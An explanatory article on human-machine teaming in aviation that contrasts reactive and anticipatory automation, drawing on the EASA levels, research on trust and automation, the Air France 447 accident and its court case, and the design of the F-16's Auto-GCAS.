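# Human-machine teaming in high-stakes operations: reactive assistance and anticipatory collaboration

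## What separates a machine that responds from one that anticipates

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and automated systems depend on each other. Researchers have studied it for decades in aircraft cockpits, industrial control rooms and military crews, and the same questions now come up in cars, operating theatres and air traffic control. The machine may be an alarm with a fixed limit or software trained on data from thousands of earlier flights. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, but the definition doesn't specify how they coordinate. Some machines act only when a person gives a command or a reading passes a limit, while others forecast what the person is about to need and start on it early.

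Suppose an airliner is crossing northern Canada at night when a passenger collapses with chest pains. With a reactive system, the pilots look up nearby airports on the flight computer, check the distance and fuel for each, and fetch the weather separately. The computer acts only when queried. An anticipatory system also follows what the crew are doing. A call from the cabin and then a radio call to the airline's doctors make a diversion likely, so the software checks runways, fuel and weather for the airports within reach, and displays the two best candidates when the radio call ends. The pilots still choose, and they may have information that the software lacks. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* (Shively, Lachter and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a medical diversion in which the pilot may have better information than the automation about the hospitals near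 a particular airport, so information has to flow in both directions.

The cockpit where the pilots must ask is an example of reactive assistance, in which the machine acts only on a command or when a measured value crosses a limit. The cockpit where the software prepares the diversion is an example of anticipatory collaboration, in which the machine predicts what its human partner will do or need and adjusts its actions or messages in advance.

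### Initiative, prediction and authority

Machines that respond and machines that anticipate differ in at least three ways. A machine can be advanced in one of these and primitive in another, so the two designs can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence.

Initiative alone does not make a machine anticipatory. A smoke alarm goes off without being asked, but it is only reacting to smoke.

Prediction comes in two kinds. Situation prediction forecasts the state of the world, such as a collision or a fall in blood pressure, without modeling the person. Intent inference estimates a person's goal or plan from their actions and the context, and a later section covers the cockpit systems that attempt it. The software in the diversion example has to do both, forecasting fuel and weather and guessing that the pilots will soon want an airport.

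A machine's authority is separate from its ability to anticipate. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into "safe mode" when its sensors detect certain faults has a lot of authority, and the National Academies committee cites it as an example of high autonomy, yet it predicts nothing and has no model of any person. The diversion software forecasts what two people will want but cannot turn the aircraft.

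A system can predict very well and still not collaborate. A weather model might forecast fog at the destination an hour ahead and never be wrong. But if it displays the forecast in a corner of the screen during the busiest minutes of the descent, with no information on whether the crew have seen it or already planned around it, the crew gain little. Predicting what the crew will do is not enough either. If software correctly guessed which airport the pilots would choose and loaded the new route without telling them, they would be flying a plan they had never seen.

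### Levels of automation, and what they leave out

Engineers have usually described how people and machines work together by how much the machine does. The best-known scale, which has ten steps, comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest step, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. Further up, the computer offers options, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation if the person approves. Above that, the computer acts unless the person vetoes it within a fixed time, and at the top it decides and acts without regard to the person. For the diversion, the steps would run from a blank screen, through a short list of airports, to a new route that takes effect unless the crew cancel it within thirty seconds.

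A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of the job the machine has taken over. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. An airline might fully automate the collection of weather reports, automate most of the fuel calculation, leave the choice of airport to the captain, and have the autopilot fly there. The scheme distinguishes between cockpits that have the same average level of automation but automate different functions, which is one reason regulators adopted it.

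Both schemes describe a division of labour, but not how the two parties keep it working when something unexpected happens. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) addressed this problem in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They wrote that early research on software agents had concentrated almost entirely on making the agents more autonomous, and they started instead from how people work together. The psychologist Herbert Clark had analysed conversation as a joint activity, something that neither speaker can do alone, and *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended his account to teams at work. *Ten Challenges* applies the result to machines and sets four requirements.

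The parties must first enter what the researchers call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together and repair misunderstandings as they appear. It includes a duty to signal before dropping out. Their example is a driver rushing someone to hospital who puts on the emergency blinkers so that other drivers stop expecting normal behaviour. The parties must also be predictable to one another, because nobody can plan their next move without some idea of the other's. They must be able to direct one another as conditions and priorities change.

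Team members must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that they can take for granted. Klein, Woods and colleagues observed a problem with this during an Army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a member of his staff to make sure that he had noticed it. Everyone could see the display, but the commander couldn't tell from it who had noticed the event, so he had to check himself, which was an aide's job.

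In 2004 these researchers thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such a compact. They pictured future agents as team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be one. Software has since become far better at interpreting language, which weakens that part of their judgement. Their concern that a machine becomes harder to predict as it adapts to its operator has held up better, and it applies directly to machines that anticipate. A pilot knows what a reactive machine will do, even though it is often unhelpful. The more initiative a machine takes in adjusting to the pilot's working style, the more reluctant the pilot may be to adjust in return, because the same button or situation no longer produces the same result.

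Designers often use alarm thresholds to decide when a machine should alert its operator, because thresholds are simple and predictable. Klein, Woods and colleagues argue that a rigid limit that ignores context will usually trip too early, so the machine interrupts too often, or too late, so it stays quiet when the crew need it. An alert that the operator considers unnecessary or premature is called a nuisance activation. Anticipatory designs can need thresholds too. Shively and colleagues point out that software that looks for better routes could propose a new one each time the wind shifts slightly. They suggest a "working agreement", a set of rules fixed in advance about who does what under which conditions. The agreement might allow a proposal only when it would reduce cost or risk by enough. This is still a threshold, but it is based on the value of interrupting the pilot rather than on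 a raw sensor reading.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Several groups have tried to turn these requirements into properties that engineers can build. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two that designers should include from the start. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily when they see a need to step in. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, focused on interdependence, asking what each party needs from the other to do its share. In a fuller 2014 account of their method, which they call coactive design, they settled on observability, predictability and directability.

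Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state. In the diversion example, the screen would show the two airports the software recommends and the ones it rejected, with the reason for each rejection. Shively and colleagues ask for this when they write that the pilot must be able to inspect the logic behind a suggested alternate airport. The software also needs some sign that the pilots have read the message.

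Predictability means that each party can rely on the other's behaviour when planning its own. Klein, Woods and colleagues cite classic research in which flight management systems, the computers that steer an airliner along its programmed route, left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A working agreement can make the automation more predictable. For example, if it may follow the route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, and must then get the pilot's approval before continuing, the pilot knows in advance when to expect a request.

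Directability means that each party can change what the other is doing. A captain who knows that one of the proposed airports has no suitable hospital nearby should be able to remove it and get a new ranking immediately, without turning off the software and starting again by hand. Otherwise, the captain can only accept or reject the machine's entire plan.

These properties can conflict. Software that reallocates tasks when it detects that a pilot is overloaded might help a great deal, but the pilot has to know about the change, and announcing it adds to the load. Shively and colleagues leave this problem open and offer a modest alternative, in which the pilot makes the change with a button or a spoken command. The system then anticipates less, but the pilot knows who is doing what.

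### How the European regulator draws the line

EASA bases its approach to AI in aviation on a version of the same distinction. Its latest final guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), builds directly on the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The guidance sorts systems that contain machine learning into levels, according to what the system does and how much authority the person keeps.

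| EASA level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers, organises or predicts information | Full | Extrapolating incoming data for the crew |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts under the person's direction | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
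| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and reshuffles tasks with the person | Partial | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | |

The step from 2A to 2B matters most for teaming. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the person reach their own goal, and designers fix the pattern of tasks beforehand. EASA does not expect shared situation awareness at this level or treat communication as essential. In collaboration (2B), the two pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks between them as they go. In EASA's example, the system manages speed during a descent, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim.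 Each task belongs to one of them at a time, and the pilot leaves the throttles alone. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) places the critical threshold between these two levels. Up to 2A, AI is arguably just more automation, but a machine that takes initiative and negotiates with the crew is unlike anything in civil cockpits today.

EASA's "collaboration" differs slightly from anticipatory collaboration because the scale ranks systems mainly by their authority. Prediction therefore appears at the lowest level, 1A. Software that inferred a pilot's plan perfectly but only recommended an airport would count as 1B. An automatic landing system that decides by itself to go around, breaking off the landing and climbing away, would rank higher, at 2A, even with no model of the pilot. The label is also fixed for each system and reflects the most that the system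 can do, even if it does much less for most of a flight. The scale covers only systems with machine learning, so a conventional autopilot has no AI level, however much of the flying it does.

The framework is still changing. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a Level 0 below the others, for software that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. In June the agency released a draft Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026) and adds guidance for Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. None of this is binding law yet. The agency made its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, and according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it is meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming.

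### Trust, awareness and the person left watching

Even with well-designed authority and good displays, a person must rely on the machine to the right degree. The standard account of this, John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, treats trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. People who trust the machine too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little ignore it where it would have helped.

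Suppose the diversion software is excellent over Europe but poor over the Arctic, because its data on remote airfields are out of date. A pilot who thinks of it as "fairly good" everywhere will trust it too little over Europe and too much over the Arctic. Shively and colleagues want the automation to display its confidence with each recommendation, so that the pilot can adjust how far to trust it. Anticipation makes this adjustment harder because the machine can be right about the fuel and still misjudge what the pilots are trying to do. A pilot who has learned how far to trust its fuel figures still doesn't know how far to trust its guesses about the crew's intentions.

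To judge a machine's advice, a person also needs an independent understanding of the situation. In the account that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s and 1990s, situation awareness consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot may read the fuel gauge correctly (perception), realise that the aircraft is burning more than planned (understanding) and see that the destination will be out of reach in forty minutes (foresight). EASA acknowledges that a machine has only a "situation representation", not awareness in this sense, but uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for convenience. The software and the pilot also draw on different information. The software has more detailed sensor data than any pilot could process, while the pilot may have heard that the cabin crew sounded worried.

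*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes what happens to operators' awareness when a machine does most of the work. The paper dealt mainly with industrial process control, but pilots and aviation researchers recognised the problem at once. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly monitoring and emergencies. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and their manual skills fade when they stop using them. As a result, operators have to take over when they are least practised and the situation demands more than ordinary skill. Researchers call a person in this state "out of the loop". Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need human intervention, may require the largest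 investment in operator training.

She also noticed that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it. In an aviation example from Klein, Woods and colleagues, ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, and the automation can correct for it without any visible sign. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limit. They then take over late or unprepared, and the aircraft lurches, even though every part of the automation may have worked as designed.

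Whether anticipation makes this better or worse is disputed. A machine with a model of its pilot might detect that the pilot has fallen behind, warn earlier and pass control more gradually. Shively and colleagues hope for similar automation that checks whether the pilot is staying "ahead of the aircraft". But pilots also maintain their awareness by thinking ahead, and software that does this for them may remove the one mental task that still kept them in the loop. In the diversion example, a captain who sees two airports on a screen may never have thought about the other six. No definition can settle the dispute, and the research is far from complete. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for NASA that includes the effect of new divisions of roles and the ability of people in such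 teams to cope with unforeseen dangers.

### Four questions for every case

The National Academies committee expected a human-AI team to outperform people or machines alone only if the people can predict the machine, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Four questions apply these conditions to a particular machine, and all four are answered in the cases that follow.

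The first difference is the trigger, which may be a command, a limit or a prediction and determines whether the design is reactive. The second is what the machine models, which may be the situation, the person, or both. A machine that forecasts the weather superbly but has no model of the pilot belongs with the fog example. The third is what information the machine gives the person, and when. It can push information, giving it to a teammate before being asked, or leave the teammate to pull it by asking. The fourth is how control passes from person to machine or back. The person may start the handover, or the machine may start it with a takeover request, a signal that the person must resume control within a stated or implied time. The handover may also come without warning.

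## Air France 447: an autopilot that returned control without warning

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had switched itself off. Two co-pilots took over by hand, but the aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down. France's air safety investigator, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), recovered both flight recorders. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight almost second by second, including much of what the computers had detected and what the pilots could see.

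### The first 46 seconds

Shortly after 02:00 (all times are UTC), the autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet and the autothrust was controlling its speed. The captain left the cockpit for his scheduled rest at 02:01:58. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32 with 807 hours on the type, was the pilot flying. The co-pilot on the left, aged 37 with 4,479 hours on the type, was monitoring. They were crossing the belt of storms near the equator, and at about 02:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly.

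An airliner calculates its speed by comparing the pressure of the air that rams into a forward-facing tube, the pitot probe, with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three of these probes, all heated. If ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, the measured pressure drops, and so does the calculated speed, usually for a minute or two. Other readings go wrong as well. In a worked example from the BEA, an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet with iced probes appears to be flying at 97 knots instead of 272, and about 300 feet lower than it is.

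The flight computers compare the three measured airspeeds and reject any that differ too much from the others. At about 02:10:04 the measured airspeeds began to drop sharply, and a second later the autopilot disconnected with an alarm that pilots call the cavalry charge. At the same moment the flight-control computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents the A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, while alternate law provides only a stall warning. The autothrust disconnected about five seconds after the autopilot. It had been slowing the aircraft, so it left the engines at 84% of their reference fan speed when level flight needed about 95%.

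By then the computers had rejected several speed readings, and a monitoring function for detecting blocked probes had triggered. The pilots' central warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. It had no message about unreliable speeds, although a maintenance message naming the pitot probes went to the airline by data link. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to worry about flying too fast.

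The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right, and in alternate law it responded to sideways stick movements in a way he wasn't used to. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop and also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The false loss of 300 feet on his display may explain why he first pulled, but the investigators could not establish why he kept pulling. When they simulated the same seconds without his inputs, the aircraft banked gradually and its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

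Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The crew had noticed the fault, but they had to identify the right procedure themselves, and neither pilot called for it. Under that procedure, pilots switch off the remaining automatic functions and hold a fixed pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe without any speed reading. The monitoring pilot read out messages from the screen in a jumbled order, then saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

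One automatic function, the flight director, came back by itself. It shows a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display to indicate where to point the aircraft. The bars vanished when the speeds disagreed and reappeared whenever two of them matched again, with the aircraft's current rate of climb as the new target. That target was 6,000 feet per minute at 02:10:26 and 1,400 from 02:10:42. Only a short text label showed the change, and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they would bring him back to cruising level.

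The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds. By 02:10:36 it was correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before the climb. The autopilot stayed off, since only a pilot can re-engage it. The false reading lasted longer on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot flying, because the monitoring pilot switched that display to another data source whose probe was still blocked.

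### The stall warning

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning on flight 447 sounded briefly at about 02:10:10. It started again at 02:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall" and a chirping noise. The computers measured the angle of attack to trigger the warning, but no cockpit instrument displayed it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

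Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have registered it, since an altitude alert had already been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The pilot flying may also have believed that they were going too fast, because the airframe was shaking, the airflow was loud, and an arrow on his speed display briefly indicated acceleration. At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying anything.

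The captain returned at 02:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning. The designers included this rule to prevent false alarms, but here it silenced the warning during a deep stall. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, which silenced it. The warning restarted ten times. To the captain, who had missed the beginning, it was one more confusing sound, and the BEA doubts that he could have saved the aircraft by then. The ground proximity warning sounded at 02:14:17, and the recordings end eleven seconds later.

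### Why the handover failed

The autopilot was purely reactive. It disconnected when sensors disagreed, and it had no model of the two pilots who were about to take over. An alarm signaled that it had disconnected, but neither the alarm nor the screen gave the reason, and the pilots had to take over the whole task in the same second. The "basic compact" that Klein and colleagues described includes a duty to signal before dropping out, but this alarm sounded only as the autopilot disconnected.

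Disconnecting the autopilot was still reasonable, because an autopilot that keeps flying on bad data can be more dangerous than one that disconnects. In 1996, a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 produced a falsely high speed reading on the captain's side. The autopilot stayed on and raised the nose, the automatic throttle reduced thrust, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

The A330's autopilot disconnected without giving the pilots a diagnosis. A reactive system could have provided much of the missing help. The computers had already detected the inconsistent airspeeds, so they could have displayed a message that the speeds were unreliable, with the pitch and thrust to hold, without predicting anything or modeling the pilots. A more anticipatory system might also have detected that the pilot's inputs conflicted with the procedure.

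Airbus, Air France and the regulators had known that airspeed probes could ice over. According to the BEA, they considered the risk under control partly because a procedure for lost airspeed readings existed. They were therefore relying on the crew to diagnose the problem.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last much longer because they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation. The crew of flight 447 probably experienced both. The BEA attributes the size of the first stick movements to startle, made worse because the pilot flying was already worried about the night flight through cloud. It considers surprise in the first three seconds normal for any crew.

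Earlier incidents support this. The investigators studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speeds in cruise, and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine of them. In a wider set of crew reports, many pilots said they had thought the warning inconsistent with the situation. On a TAM flight in 2003, which was not among the 13, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one as far as the stick would go. They pushed forward when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

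Researchers can separate the effect of surprise from the effects of weather and darkness in a simulator, but not in real incidents. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall both when they expected it and when they did not. All of them had practised beforehand, yet they had more trouble following the trained steps when the stall surprised them. The pilots of flight 447 had practised mainly expected stalls, at around 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is much wider than in cruise.

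### Do people recover worse when machines do more?

Bainbridge's irony is that automation leaves people the hardest moments and the least practice, so people should do worse when they take over from more automated systems. Onnasch and colleagues tested this idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated and correlated the rankings with performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

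More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 on average across 16 studies), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across eleven). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Performance seemed to suffer most when machines went from analysing information to choosing the action, as an autopilot in cruise does. Across six studies that covered both kinds of automation, the correlation between this shift and manual recovery was −0.90. That result is not decisive, because only two of the six measured recovery after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and only three used experts.

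The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of studies was reasonable but doubt that the results carry over to complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so a trend from small laboratory tasks can't predict how a crew will do in a control room. They would rather derive design principles from observations in realistic settings. Their experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, published in 2019, did not show the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had already defended the underlying model against another critic, David Kaber. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying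 some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness to designers.

The trade-off is plausible, but its size in real operations is unknown. Flight 447 also shows that ranking automation by degree leaves out how clear the displays are. The pilots had to take over a task they rarely practised, with crossbars that pointed up and a warning that stopped when the stall deepened. Another aircraft with the same degree of automation and clearer displays might have been much easier to recover. Drivers of automated cars face a similar problem with even less time, as a later section describes.

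### Was it training and teamwork instead?

Some of the evidence points to the crew and their preparation more than to the machine. The 13 earlier crews had a similar failure and skipped the same procedure, but their aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet. The sustained pull on the stick distinguished flight 447 from these cases. A pilot who understood how thin the margins are at high altitude would have known that climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute was using up speed.

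The crew also coordinated poorly. The captain left the cockpit without formally naming a deputy in front of both co-pilots, and he had implicitly chosen the less experienced one. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced co-pilot began to lead, but nobody said so. The pilot flying never said what pitch or altitude he was aiming for, and his colleague told him to go down without giving him a target. The BEA judged that Air France's training did not systematically prepare co-pilots to act as relief captain.

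Design contributed to several of these human failures. One pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with a sidestick, so the monitoring pilot had to infer the pull from the instruments. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator within the previous six months, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed without setting off any warnings. On flight 447 the same fault produced a stream of messages, none of which identified the speed readings as the problem.

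The BEA essentially concluded that another crew would also have missed the procedure and disregarded the first, brief stall warning, but it did not conclude the same about the sustained pull. Design therefore seems to best explain why the crew didn't diagnose the problem, while training and teamwork seem to best explain why they didn't keep the aircraft steady without a diagnosis. Better training might well have saved this flight, but it was unwise to depend on pilots remembering the procedure when none of the 13 crews in the study used it.

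### Changes and the criminal case

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, including some on pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and the relief of captains. In its analysis, it questioned whether flight directors should reappear on their own, and suggested that a visual stall signal and angle-of-attack information would help pilots make sense of the stall warning. It added that a warning that keeps working when the speed readings fail might also help. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that regulators changed the rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training. Before the crash, EASA had confirmed how serious probe icing was but had decided not to make replacing the probes mandatory, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Airbus and Air France had begun fitting new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

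French courts have since disagreed about who was responsible. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors, who had asked for an acquittal, changed their position at the appeal hearings in late 2025, arguing that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and that Air France had not trained its crews to deal with them, as Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025) reports.

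On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and that the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes surrounding the pilots' actions. The ruling goes further than the accident investigation, which does not assign blame and lists the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. Airbus had cited the crew's errors in its defence. Both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court, which AP expects could prolong the case for years.

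## Two systems that take control from the pilot: Auto-GCAS and the 737 MAX's MCAS

Some systems take control from a pilot who is already flying, whereas the autopilot of flight 447 gave up control at a bad moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 fighter pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and the manufacturer credits it with saving 13 pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners because of false sensor readings. Both crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

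### How Auto-GCAS prevents a crash

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident that investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too long on a target, or passed out in a hard turn because the acceleration drained blood from the brain. According to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

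A US defence analysis from 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed, even though the services had added numerous ground warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe the analysis in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, which traces the thirty-year development of Auto-GCAS. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may misread it or carry out the wrong manoeuvre. Pilots also switch off systems that warn them too often. The engineers therefore automated the whole recovery.

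The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights, and its navigation system continuously tracks its position on that map. The software projects the flight path forward and extracts a profile of the terrain the aircraft could reach from its current manoeuvre. It also models the path the aircraft would follow if a hard recovery began now. As long as that recovery would clear the ground comfortably, the software does not intervene. When the margin is almost gone, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

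Auto-GCAS's designers followed three rules, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid a collision. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense even though it is the system's purpose, because a fighter spends much of its time safe from the ground, and a violent pull-up at the wrong moment can be dangerous. Pulling up earlier would leave more margin for error, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they would turn the system off.

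### The nuisance budget

A deliberate dive at a target can follow the same flight path as a dive with an unconscious pilot. Earlier designers tried to tell the two apart by height above the ground. The Auto-GCAS team used time instead, and asked how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it premature.

They measured this in a 1997 flight-test programme with Sweden, which had joined the project after American money ran out. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still avoid the ground. The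 engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. The same figure applies to any aircraft, because the calculation of the last moment already accounts for how sharply that aircraft can turn.

In this example of the timing, all the figures are invented except for the 5 g and the 1.5 seconds. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 800 feet per second, losing 400 feet of height every second. Rolling the wings level takes one second, so the aircraft loses 400 feet. In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g holds the aircraft up and 4 g bends its path, so it follows a curve with a radius of about v²/4g, or 5,000 feet. Levelling out from 30 degrees along that curve takes another 5,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 670 feet. The recovery must therefore begin no lower than 1,070 feet. The nuisance budget adds 1.5 seconds of descent, or 600 feet.

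| Time (illustrative) | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5,000 ft | The pilot passes out in the dive |
| 6.3 s | 2,470 ft | A pull-up here would annoy a conscious pilot, who could safely wait |
| 8.3 s | 1,670 ft | The nuisance budget begins and the software starts the roll |
| 9.3 s | 1,270 ft | The wings are level and the 5 g pull begins |
| 9.8 s | 1,070 ft | If nothing had happened yet, this would be the last chance to start |
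| 12.6 s | 600 ft | The aircraft is level and begins to climb |

In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the calculation gives a starting height of about 4,200 feet. A fixed limit of 1,670 feet would be far too late in this dive, and one of 4,200 feet would interrupt the shallower dive about six seconds too soon.

The 1.5 seconds also limit how much error the system can tolerate. The terrain map, navigation system and recovery model are all slightly wrong, so the software has to start the recovery early enough to cover their combined errors. If those errors required more than 1.5 seconds of margin, the designers would have to choose between annoying pilots and failing to prevent some crashes. Better maps and sensors therefore made the system more acceptable to pilots as well as safer.

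Auto-GCAS relies on situation prediction and has no sensor that checks whether the pilot is awake. Flight tests showed that a conscious pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remain, and the designers built that number in as a constant. The system can therefore distinguish most deliberate dives from accidental ones without inferring the pilot's intentions during the flight. But it can't help any earlier, even when something has obviously gone wrong.

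Two incidents over Nevada in 2020 show how late Auto-GCAS acts. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that one pilot lost consciousness at 15,800 feet and that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet. The other passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system engaged at about 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have acted too late without the system.

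### Whether pilots trust it

Pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, so it only works if they are willing to leave it on. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the most important reason they trusted the system was that it gave no false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, which they had seen in tests, and liked that its recovery maneuver matched the one they had learned in training.

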